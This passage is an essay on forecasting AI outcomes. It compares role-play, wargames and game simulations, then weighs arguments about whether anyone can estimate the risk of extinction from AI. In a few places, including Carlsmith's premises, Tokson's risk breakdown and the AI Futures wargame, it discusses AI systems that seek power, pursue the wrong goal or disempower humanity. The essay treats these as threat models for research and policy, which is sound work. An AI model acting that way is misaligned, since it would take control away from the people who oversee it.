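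Some students read about a conflict and picked the most likely decision from a list. Game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, did the same. Other students took the roles of the people involved and negotiated, and Green counted their decision as their forecast. He excluded answers from anyone who recognised the real conflict. The table shows the percentage of forecasts that were right.

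| Conflict | Guessing | Students judging alone | Game theorists | Students in role-plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists seek public money | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players dispute their pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker wants to sell through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company attempts a takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Managers consider investing in new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
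| Employee disputes her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria dispute water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses dispute their pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The role-plays were more accurate than the game theorists in all eight conflicts. The most common answer was correct in seven of the conflicts for the role-plays and in three for the game theorists. Beforehand, Green and a colleague had asked 77 people interested in conflicts how accurate they expected each method to be. The median guess was 50% for the game theorists and 40% for the role-plays.

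The role-players were students, so their advantage probably came from the method rather than from experience. Experience didn't seem to help people who judged alone either. Game theorists with less than five years' experience were right 38% of the time, and those with five or more years were right 29% of the time. Green also found, in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, that more experienced experts on conflict were no more accurate than less experienced ones. In that study the experts were right 32% of the time and undergraduates 29%, according to INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*.

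People predict decisions in a conflict better by acting out the roles than by imagining them. In the experiments in *Role Thinking*, participants considered how each side would see a conflict before predicting the decision. Naval postgraduate students, who counted as experts, were right 31% of the time and second-year students 33%, compared with 28% for guessing. Groups of students who acted out the same nine conflicts were right 60% of the time. This is probably because each side keeps responding to the other, and one person can't work through all of those responses in her head. An AI forecaster who asks herself what she would do as president of China may therefore gain very little.

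A cheaper method, structured comparison with similar past conflicts, falls in between. Forecasters who used it were right 45% of the time, according to *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*. But it may be hard to find a past conflict that resembles one over transformative AI.

Green's eight conflicts are a small sample, and he found no sign that the game theorists had built formal models, so he may have tested their intuition rather than their theory. For most of the conflicts, he also listed the possible decisions after the dispute was over, whereas a real forecaster has to think of them herself. In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (2002), a commentary on Green's first study, J. Scott Armstrong argued that the study's design favoured game theory and that the true advantage of role-play was probably larger. Armstrong worked with Green on several of these experiments,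 so a replication by other researchers would be more convincing.

The role-players also had to predict only one decision. A game about AI strings many decisions together, and each depends on the ones before it. If players got each key decision right 62% of the time, the chance of getting six in a row right would be

0.62⁶ ≈ 6%

Even if role-play works as well for AI as it did for Green's conflicts, the final state of a long game is very unlikely to match the future. Role-play is better suited to narrower questions, such as how China would respond to a particular proposal for inspecting data centres. Negotiating doesn't help players predict whether a new training method will work, so Intelligence Rising uses dice for this.

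### Perla and McGrady's case for wargames

Supporters of wargames often think prediction is the wrong goal. Perla and McGrady, two analysts at the US Center for Naval Analyses, argue in *Why Wargaming Works* (2011) that games give people "synthetic experience". Unlike someone reading a report about a disaster, a player has to act, explain her choices to other people and deal with the results. Perla and McGrady believe this prepares leaders for the stress of a real crisis, even if its details differ from the game's.

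They want designers to choose events by the severity of their consequences rather than by how likely they seem. Otherwise, officials can too easily dismiss an event as improbable and never think about how they would respond.

Most of the evidence cited for these exercises is anecdotal, and not all of the anecdotes describe successes. The US Navy's games of the 1920s and 1930s are credited with helping to train the commanders who won the war in the Pacific, though those officers also had decades of other training. A 2004 game run by the Federal Emergency Management Agency did not seem to help the agency respond to Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

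Making an event feel real could also mislead a forecaster. Perla and McGrady describe how President Clinton read *The Cobra Event*, a novel about biological terrorism, and was so alarmed that he asked intelligence experts to assess it. The White House ran a wargame about bioterrorism at about the same time, and Clinton then asked Congress for another $294 million for counterterrorism. The money may have been a wise use of funds, but neither a novel nor a game provides much evidence about how likely an attack is. Similarly, a player who loses control of an AI in a tense game may raise her probability of catastrophe without learning anything that should change it.

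### Learning the designer's assumptions

The most serious objection to games as training is that players may simply learn what the designer believes. Perla and McGrady's own example is Dark Winter, a two-day exercise about a smallpox attack held in June 2001. The players included former senator Sam Nunn, who played the president, and former governors. The designers assumed that each infected person would infect ten others. At that rate, one case leads to 100,000 new cases in the fifth round of infection, compared with 243 if each person infects three others.

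Critics said the exercise greatly exaggerated the threat. Nunn nevertheless told Congress that the exercise had convinced him that public health was a national security issue and that the country was unprepared. He may have been right, but the desperation he described in the players came partly from a number the designers had to guess.

In an AI game, the equivalent number is the speed of progress. Suppose a project succeeds if at least one of three dice shows a six. The chance of success each turn is 1 − (5/6)³, or 42%, so developing six technologies one after another would take an average of about 14 turns. If a five also counted, the chance would be 70% and the average would fall to between 8 and 9 turns. These rules are invented for illustration, but any such game needs some rule for the speed of progress, and if AGI arrives in 2035 in the game, that date is mostly a result of the rule.

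Avin and colleagues acknowledge that their game assumes fairly rapid progress, which is far from certain. They chose this partly to make the game more exciting and partly because they could not realistically simulate the politics of 2050 or 2100. They remind players of this bias in every debrief, but a reminder may not be enough to correct it, just as Fischhoff's instructions did not remove hindsight bias.

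The starting scenario can matter just as much. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, one player controls the AI and draws its goals at random, so the other players don't know whether it is on their side. Someone who played two versions reported that the humans won easily when a cautious and competent US government led an international pause, but that the AIs won easily when the game gave those qualities to the Chinese government instead. Two games are far too few to prove anything, but the difference suggests that players should ask how much the organisers' choice of scenario determined the result.

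Designers also leave out things they cannot imagine or would rather not think about. Perla and McGrady call this the "sanitary fantasy". They doubt that anyone designing a game about the Iraq war would have included the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib, which badly damaged the US position in the Arab world. An opponent who can act freely can add some surprises, but opponents have blind spots too. Playing more games is a slow way to uncover rare events. An event with a 2% chance of appearing in each game has a 42% chance (0.98⁴³) of not appearing in 43 games.

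### How designers can reduce the problem

Perla and McGrady recommend combining several types of game. Role-play lets people experience the pressure of dealing with others. A board game with visible rules lets them see, and even change, how the model turns decisions into results. A computer game is easier to record and repeat than a live game with many players. An organiser could use a board game to let players set the odds of an AI breakthrough, then play again with odds they consider too high or too low. If international agreements collapse under both settings, the result is less likely to come from that assumption.

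AI players might make role-plays easier to repeat. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a November 2025 game in which NATO defence attachés faced an AI-run opponent in an imaginary Arctic crisis. The organisers tested whether an off-the-shelf AI system, with a little preparation, could behave credibly as a hostile state. The CIA and In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, have also explored how people and conversational AI can collaborate, as Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues describe in *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025).

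An opponent can seem credible to players and still behave differently from the real one. AI players would also bring their own assumptions to every game. If a model tends to portray China as more aggressive than it is, a thousand games with that model will repeat the mistake.

Organisers could add some real-world feedback by turning the surprises from each debrief into forecasting questions with resolution dates. If players were surprised that a government in the game took over an AI company, they could each estimate the chance that a real government will do so within two years. Some early Intelligence Rising games started in an imagined 2020, so the organisers could already compare the first few turns with what happened.

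### Worlds that can be replayed

Computer games can provide feedback that the world never does, because players can load a saved position, change one decision and play on. Historians cannot rerun the 2010s to find out what would have happened if governments had regulated AI earlier.

IARPA, which sponsored the tournaments on world politics, used this idea in a programme called FOCUS. Intelligence analysts who review a failure often conclude that a different method would have prevented it, but they have no way to check. The programme therefore had hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations, including the strategy game *Civilization V*, in which players build a society from ancient times to the space age. Researchers could then check which ways of reasoning about "what if" questions gave the right answers.

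The Forecasting Research Institute uses Freeciv, a free game in the same style. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes a benchmark in which AI systems read a report on a game in progress and answer questions about its future. The computer then continues the game and scores the forecasts against what happens. Researchers get results quickly and can also test rare events and alternative histories.

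Replays are especially useful for separating conditional forecasts, which give the chance of one event if another happens, from causal forecasts, which estimate how much the second event changes the chance of the first. People easily confuse the two. In Alexander's example, a weak economy helps the opposition win an election, so the economy may be more likely to do badly if the opposition wins, even if electing the opposition wouldn't hurt the economy.

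Suppose that half the societies in a game are rich and half are poor, and that 80% of the rich ones build universities but only 20% of the poor ones do. A university raises a rich society's chance of winning from 55% to 60%, and a poor one's from 15% to 20%. The chances of winning are then

with a university: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%

without one: 0.2 × 55% + 0.8 × 15% = 23%

A forecaster who only watched games would see a gap of 29 percentage points, although universities add just 5 points in either kind of society. The rest of the gap exists because rich societies build more universities. A researcher could find the true effect by replaying the saved games with and without universities, but she would need about 750 replays of each version to reliably distinguish a 5-point difference from chance. That many replays are feasible on a computer but not in a tabletop exercise.

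Forecasts about AI policy face the same problem. Governments may pass strict AI laws mainly after a frightening incident. If so, catastrophe could be more likely in worlds with strict laws than in worlds without them, even if the laws reduce the risk. Practising on replays might teach a forecaster to ask why the laws passed before using them as evidence.

Replays could also help people practise estimating small probabilities, which are hard to test against a single outcome. If a society collapses in 2 of 100 replays, a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance of collapse can see that her estimate was too high.

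It is uncertain how much of this would carry over to AI. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Alexander accepts that the real world is harder to predict than Freeciv, but sees no obvious reason why its gaps in accuracy between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts should differ from those in Freeciv. If he is right, tests in Freeciv can show how much less to trust a system's causal forecasts than its ordinary ones, but not how accurate they will be in the real world.

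Using Freeciv to train people to forecast is more doubtful. Its designers decided which technologies exist, what each one does and which discoveries lead to it. Someone who plays a hundred games will forecast the game better because they have learned these facts, much as Paich and Sterman's students improved by remembering the size of the market. Nobody knows the equivalent facts for AI, and the main disagreements about transformative AI are over what they are.

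## Does lack of practice disqualify a judgment about transformative AI?

Forecasters can practise on games, old technologies and one-year questions about AI, but nobody has practised on the arrival of transformative AI itself. Some people conclude that nobody's opinion about it deserves special attention. In steps, their argument is roughly:

1. Skilled judgment requires practice with feedback.
2. Nobody has practised judging when transformative AI will arrive, or what it will do, and then learned the outcome.
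3. So nobody is an expert on these questions.
4. So nobody's judgment about them deserves more weight than anyone else's.

People often add that governments should therefore ignore the risks, but that needs a further premise about how to act when nobody knows.

In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within about a century at one in six. The Washington Legal Foundation replied in *Can Big Government Fend Off Human Extinction* (2020) that a person who announces such a number "has not a clue what he's talking about", whether or not the world ends. The article accepts that someone might respectably predict that the Sun will engulf the Earth in billions of years. Astronomers have never practised that prediction on our Sun, but they have a well-tested theory of how stars age. Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, and a forecast can also rest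 on theory or calculation. A defender of the strict view must therefore also show that judgments about transformative AI lack those supports.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor try to show this for estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They go through the ways a forecaster could justify such an estimate to a sceptic.

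Car insurers estimate risk by counting similar past events. Their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they compare, which is good enough for setting prices. A forecaster can't use this method for extinction caused by AI, because no past event resembles it. Scientists use a theory to estimate the risk from asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can estimate how often large ones happen, and they know from physics roughly how large an asteroid would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable theory of how people might lose control of AI.

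Narayanan and Kapoor call probabilities that rest only on a forecaster's own judgment "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Even after months of debate, a quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less.

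A good record on other questions does not help much, in their view. If someone who was excellent at predicting elections announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, we would not believe her. Rare events cause a further problem. Suppose that one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and that another does too but never says less than 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the second forecaster's Brier score is worse on average by only

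0.01³ / 3 ≈ 0.0000003

Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts for average scores to distinguish a forecaster who overestimates rare events from one who doesn't. They conclude that nobody can detect this habit. That goes too far, because an evaluator could look at the rare events separately. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, that is fairly strong evidence that her estimates are too high, because the chance of this result would be only about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰) if her estimates were right. But it would not show that she overestimates the risk from AI, which may be very different from those 300 events.

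Narayanan and Kapoor mainly object to governments using these estimates, not to academics producing them or companies consulting them. A government that restricts AI development limits people's freedom, so they think it owes the public an explanation, and a probability without a method behind it doesn't provide one. They also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who believe AI could change the world are more likely to become AI researchers. They accept forecasts of AI milestones because forecasters can build a relevant track record on those.

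The two extended this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), noting that the effects of policies are also very uncertain. Nobody can reliably calculate the benefits a country would lose by restricting AI, and they think some restrictions would make catastrophe more likely. But in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and plan to test regularly how close it is to doing so.

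### Karnofsky on a question without a field

Karnofsky agrees in *AI Timelines* (2021) that no field of experts is devoted to studying transformative AI, but he does not think people should wait for one. The relevant knowledge is spread across several fields. Comparing AI models with brains takes some neuroscience, and judging whether AI could cause explosive economic growth takes economics. AI researchers know part of the answer, but he compares relying on them alone to relying on solar energy companies to forecast climate change. He also doubts that the subject would make a natural academic field, since it is more like predicting who will win an election than studying how governments work.

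He describes a sceptical reaction that he has partly shared. The claims are wild and resemble self-delusion, the sceptic does not trust himself to assess them, and the group of people discussing them is small, homogeneous and insular. The sceptic therefore wants to hear no more until hundreds or thousands of experts have criticised each other's work and reached a consensus like the one on climate change. Karnofsky rejects only this last step, for three reasons:

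- A mature field could take decades to develop, and each extra year of preparation for transformative AI may be valuable.
- People are more likely to find the flaw in a claim if it becomes influential enough to attract serious critics.
- Someone who always waits for a consensus will never be among the first to respond to a new danger.

The shortage of time is a reason to prepare, but it makes no particular date more likely. Criticism can provide evidence, as long as able critics take part. Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky then helped to run, published long reports on many of these questions and paid outside experts to review them. But Karnofsky acknowledged that the people with the best objections might find the subject too silly to engage with.

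Karnofsky's last reason may misread cautious people. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* objects to treating them as people who share the worried person's view of the world but have chosen a bad strategy. They may instead require more evidence before they consider the danger likely. Karnofsky can reply that requiring more evidence would make them respond late to some real dangers, and they can answer that his standard would have them respond to more false alarms. Which standard is better depends on how common false alarms are and how burdensome it is to respond to one.

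### Practising part of the question

One reply is that some people have had relevant practice, because forecasting transformative AI involves several smaller questions and people get feedback on some of them. For example, forecasters can predict how much the next generation of AI models will cost to train and find out within a year or two whether they were right.

The law professor Matthew Tokson makes a similar point about extinction in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). Tokson divides the risk into three parts: people develop AI with greater general capabilities than humans, they fail to align it with human goals, and it drives humanity extinct. Each part has some precedents. Machines already beat people at chess and Go, existing AI systems sometimes pursue the wrong goal, and humans have driven many less capable species extinct. Tokson suggests estimating the probability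 of each part and multiplying the results.

However, practice on one part does not make up for ignorance about another. Suppose a forecaster puts the first part at 80 to 90%, the second at 20 to 50% and the third at 0.1 to 50%. The product could be anything from 0.016% to 22.5%, a range of about 1,400-fold. Even if practice removed all doubt about the first two parts, the product would still have a 500-fold range.

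People can also disagree about which precedents to use. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), Alexander notes that one person could count about a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none of which killed humanity, while another could count about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent human species wiped out its predecessor. The first comparison suggests a risk near 0% and the second a risk near 100%. Practice on benchmark questions will not help anyone choose between them.

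Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, find the same difficulty in arguments about whether AI will transform society. Technical experts know more than the public about whether computing power can keep growing. But much of the disagreement concerns whether intelligence has to be biological, how far ahead people can sensibly predict, and whether technological progress keeps accelerating. Starting from the growth of coal mining, the historian Henry Adams predicted in 1909 that by 2025 the pace of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity". Knowing more about mining would not have helped him judge whether he was right to extend the trend.

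### Checking the reasoning

Another reply is that skilled judgment does not always require feedback. Watson thinks people can train methodical reasoning even where feedback is poor. Others can check the steps of such reasoning before anyone knows the outcome. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), for example, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the risk of catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true.

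| Premise, in rough form | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, and afford, highly capable AI that makes and follows plans | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
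| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's six premises gives about a 5% chance of catastrophe, which he later raised to more than 10%. A critic can check the arithmetic, ask whether two premises overlap, or look for routes to catastrophe that the list leaves out. Carlsmith himself pointed out that a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, and that he mostly discussed the subject with friends and colleagues already worried about it.

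These checks can't settle what each number should be. If every probability were 10 percentage points lower, the product would be 1.6%. If each were 10 points higher, with the last one capped at 100%, it would be about 13%, or eight times as much. Reasonable people could easily disagree by 10 points in either direction on such questions.

Outsiders have checked Karnofsky's essay too. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* compared his probabilities with the reports he cited and judged the probabilities reasonable. It also found that credible experts had reviewed all but two of the reports. This helps a reader who has no time to read the reports, but it does not show that the reports are right.

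### Opinions from people who are not proven experts

Even if nobody is an expert on transformative AI, some people's judgment about it may be better than others'. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) discusses a definition by the philosopher Jäger, under which, roughly, a person is an authority for you if you correctly believe that she is much better placed than you are to help you learn about the subject. Authority in this sense depends on who is asking, so someone can have it without being an expert. An economist who has spent a year studying AI investment might be an authority for a mayor, but not for a forecaster who has studied it for ten years.

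The nuclear specialists in Tetlock's long-range study may be an example of good judgment without practice. They had not practised 25-year forecasts, yet they did better than other forecasters, though this advantage depended on three countries.

How much an unproven opinion should count depends on how accurate the forecaster is likely to be. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance of transformative AI by 2040, then hears a forecaster say that it will arrive by then. If the forecaster is only slightly better than a coin, she might say this in 60% of the cases where it is true and 40% where it is false. Hearing her opinion should multiply the odds by 60/40, or 1.5, which raises the 30% to 39%. A forecaster who was right 90% of the time in both kinds of case would raise it to 79%.

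Nobody knows the true likelihood ratio for a forecaster without a record. If she would have said "by 2040" whether or not it was true, perhaps because all her friends say it, the ratio is 1 and her opinion should not change anyone's estimate. Ten forecasters who have read the same few reports may provide little more evidence than one.

Surveys don't resolve this question. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that the AI experts who were least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. The arguments for concern may be good and persuade people who learn about them, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to study its safety, as Narayanan and Kapoor would point out.

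### Sceptics have not practised either

If lack of practice disqualifies someone who gives a 20% chance of catastrophe, it also disqualifies someone who gives 0.01%. Alexander uses the term "safe uncertainty fallacy" for the common mistake of arguing that AI will be fine because nobody can predict what it will do. He was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press and that existential risk from AI was one distant possibility among many. Alexander asks readers to imagine a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. We would know almost nothing about what it would do, but few people would find that reassuring.

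Alexander goes on to say that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% chance. This does not work either, because ignorance by itself does not support any particular probability. For example, someone who has no idea whether a hidden ball is red, blue or green can't give each colour a 50% chance, since the total would be 150%.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make some judgments they haven't practised. In 2024 they wrote that policies restricting AI development were likely to increase existential risk, and in 2025 they predicted that AI would take decades to transform the economy. A reader of the 2024 essay objected that the risk could also turn out to be high, and that policies should be helpful in that case too.

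They argue that the burden of evidence falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That is a reasonable principle for a government, but it only determines who has to make the case. It doesn't make extinction less likely, just as the presumption of innocence doesn't make a defendant less likely to have committed the crime.

The burden of proof can also shift without anyone gaining practice. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, recalls in her first Substack post that claiming human-level AI might arrive in the first half of this century used to require strong evidence. A 2016 post used 8,500 words to argue for a chance of just over 10% by 2036.

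### Deciding without a good number

Governments have to choose a policy even if every forecast is poor, and doing nothing is also a choice. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on when they warned against its launch in 1986. Officials often have to rely on imprecise and contested estimates because they have nothing better.

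Tokson recommends "maximin" for such cases, choosing the policy with the least bad worst outcome. This rule doesn't require precise probabilities, so it can justify caution without providing a reason to trust a forecast. It doesn't always identify a best policy, though. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions could also increase the risk of catastrophe, restricting AI and not restricting it may have equally bad worst cases.

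Rough probabilities can be enough for some decisions. If a policy costs $1 billion and would prevent a catastrophe that does $100 billion of damage, it is worth adopting when the chance of that catastrophe is above

1 / 100 = 1%

If the two median estimates from the persuasion tournament applied to this catastrophe, the AI experts' 3% would justify the policy and the superforecasters' 0.38% would not. Both estimates would justify a policy with a threshold of 0.1%, and neither would justify one with a threshold of 10%. Officials therefore need to decide which group to believe only when the threshold falls between the two estimates. They would also struggle to calculate the threshold, because some people count every future life that extinction would prevent as part of the loss.

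Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help whether the risk is large or small, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they accept that precautionary restrictions are sometimes warranted but want a stronger justification for them, especially if a less restrictive measure would work.

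This approach covers many useful policies, but Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some choices involve a conflict. Releasing powerful models openly lets more people use them for defence, but it might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. In 2025 the two recommended cautiously pursuing policies of this kind. Anyone who makes that choice relies on a view of how likely such an AI is, even without giving a number.

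### Four possible verdicts

Someone who hears a forecast about AI can respond in at least four ways:

- *Ignore it.* She leaves her own estimate unchanged. The author of *Red teaming existential risk from AI* recommends dismissing long-range forecasts made with low confidence.
- *Widen its uncertainty.* She treats the forecast as a rough guide and considers outcomes further from it.
- *Weigh its reasons.* She judges the argument on its merits and gives little weight to who made it. This takes time and some knowledge of the subject.
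- *Defer to it.* She adopts the forecaster's number in place of her own, which makes sense if the forecaster has a good record on similar questions.

Widening the uncertainty in a forecast need not make someone more relaxed about AI, because it makes very early arrival more likely as well as very late arrival. Suppose a forecaster expects transformative AI in 10 years, with an 80% chance that it takes between 5 and 20 years. A listener who doubts her skill keeps the 10-year estimate but widens the 80% range to between 2.5 and 40 years. If the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, the chance of arrival within three years rises from about 1% to 13%, and the chance that it takes more than 30 years rises from about 2% to 15%.

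When a listener reduces her uncertainty to a single probability, the result depends on how she combines the possibilities. Suppose she thinks 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10% are equally likely to be the right chance of extinction. The ordinary average is 2.8%, mostly because of the 10%. The geometric mean, which averages the estimates on a logarithmic scale, is only 0.3%. She would use the ordinary average to calculate expected losses, so her uncertainty would not justify treating the risk as negligible.

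### Applying the verdicts to three claims

| Verdict | Benchmark score next year | Arrival date of transformative AI | Probability of extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | No | No | Ignore the precision of the number |
| Widen | Somewhat | A lot | By orders of magnitude |
| Weigh the reasons | Helpful | Essential | Essential |
| Defer | Yes, to people with good records | No | No |

A listener can mostly defer on next year's benchmark scores to forecasters who have done well on similar questions or to the median of a large group. She should allow for a higher score than they expect, since most forecasters have underestimated progress. She should also read the question carefully before drawing conclusions from the answer. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their essay, more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus gave a combined 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before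 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast because the question was about performance on graduate exams, but they thought it meant little for policy.

The reasons behind a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive are much more useful than the date itself. The table shows the main probability estimates that Karnofsky compared in 2021, along with his own.

| Method | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
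|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | About 20% | About 50% | About 70% |
| Cost of training a model as large as a human brain | Over 10% | About 50% (by 2055) | About 80% |
| History of AI research effort | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's overall judgment | Over 10% | About 50% | About 67% |

The estimate based on research effort is the lowest because it uses only how long people have tried to build transformative AI, how much they have invested, and the fact that they have not yet succeeded. It deliberately leaves out what AI systems can do, so a listener who has seen their recent progress has good reason to raise the estimate. She can do so without knowing the forecaster's record.

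If she wanted to defer, she would have trouble choosing whom to trust. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, participants argue about whether Cotra's 2020 median date of 2050 has aged worse than the views of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime AI-safety writer. In 2017 Yudkowsky made an even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by January 1, 2030. Nobody can yet check either view against the outcome.

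Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest when applied to estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that experts' estimates of the chance of AI doom range from 0% (Yann LeCun) to almost 100% (Yudkowsky), with Geoffrey Hinton at about 50%. Someone who defers to one of these experts is only picking a number, and accuracy on short-range questions has not shown which expert's estimate to choose.

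But she would be wrong to ignore the experts' reasons as well, because she has had no more practice at such estimates than they have. Field found that experts roughly divide into those who see AI as a tool people can control and those who see it as an agent people can't control. In Carlsmith's list, that disagreement mostly concerns how hard it is to build safe systems. Researchers can test parts of that question on existing models, so she can revise her estimate as the results come in, although future systems may behave differently.
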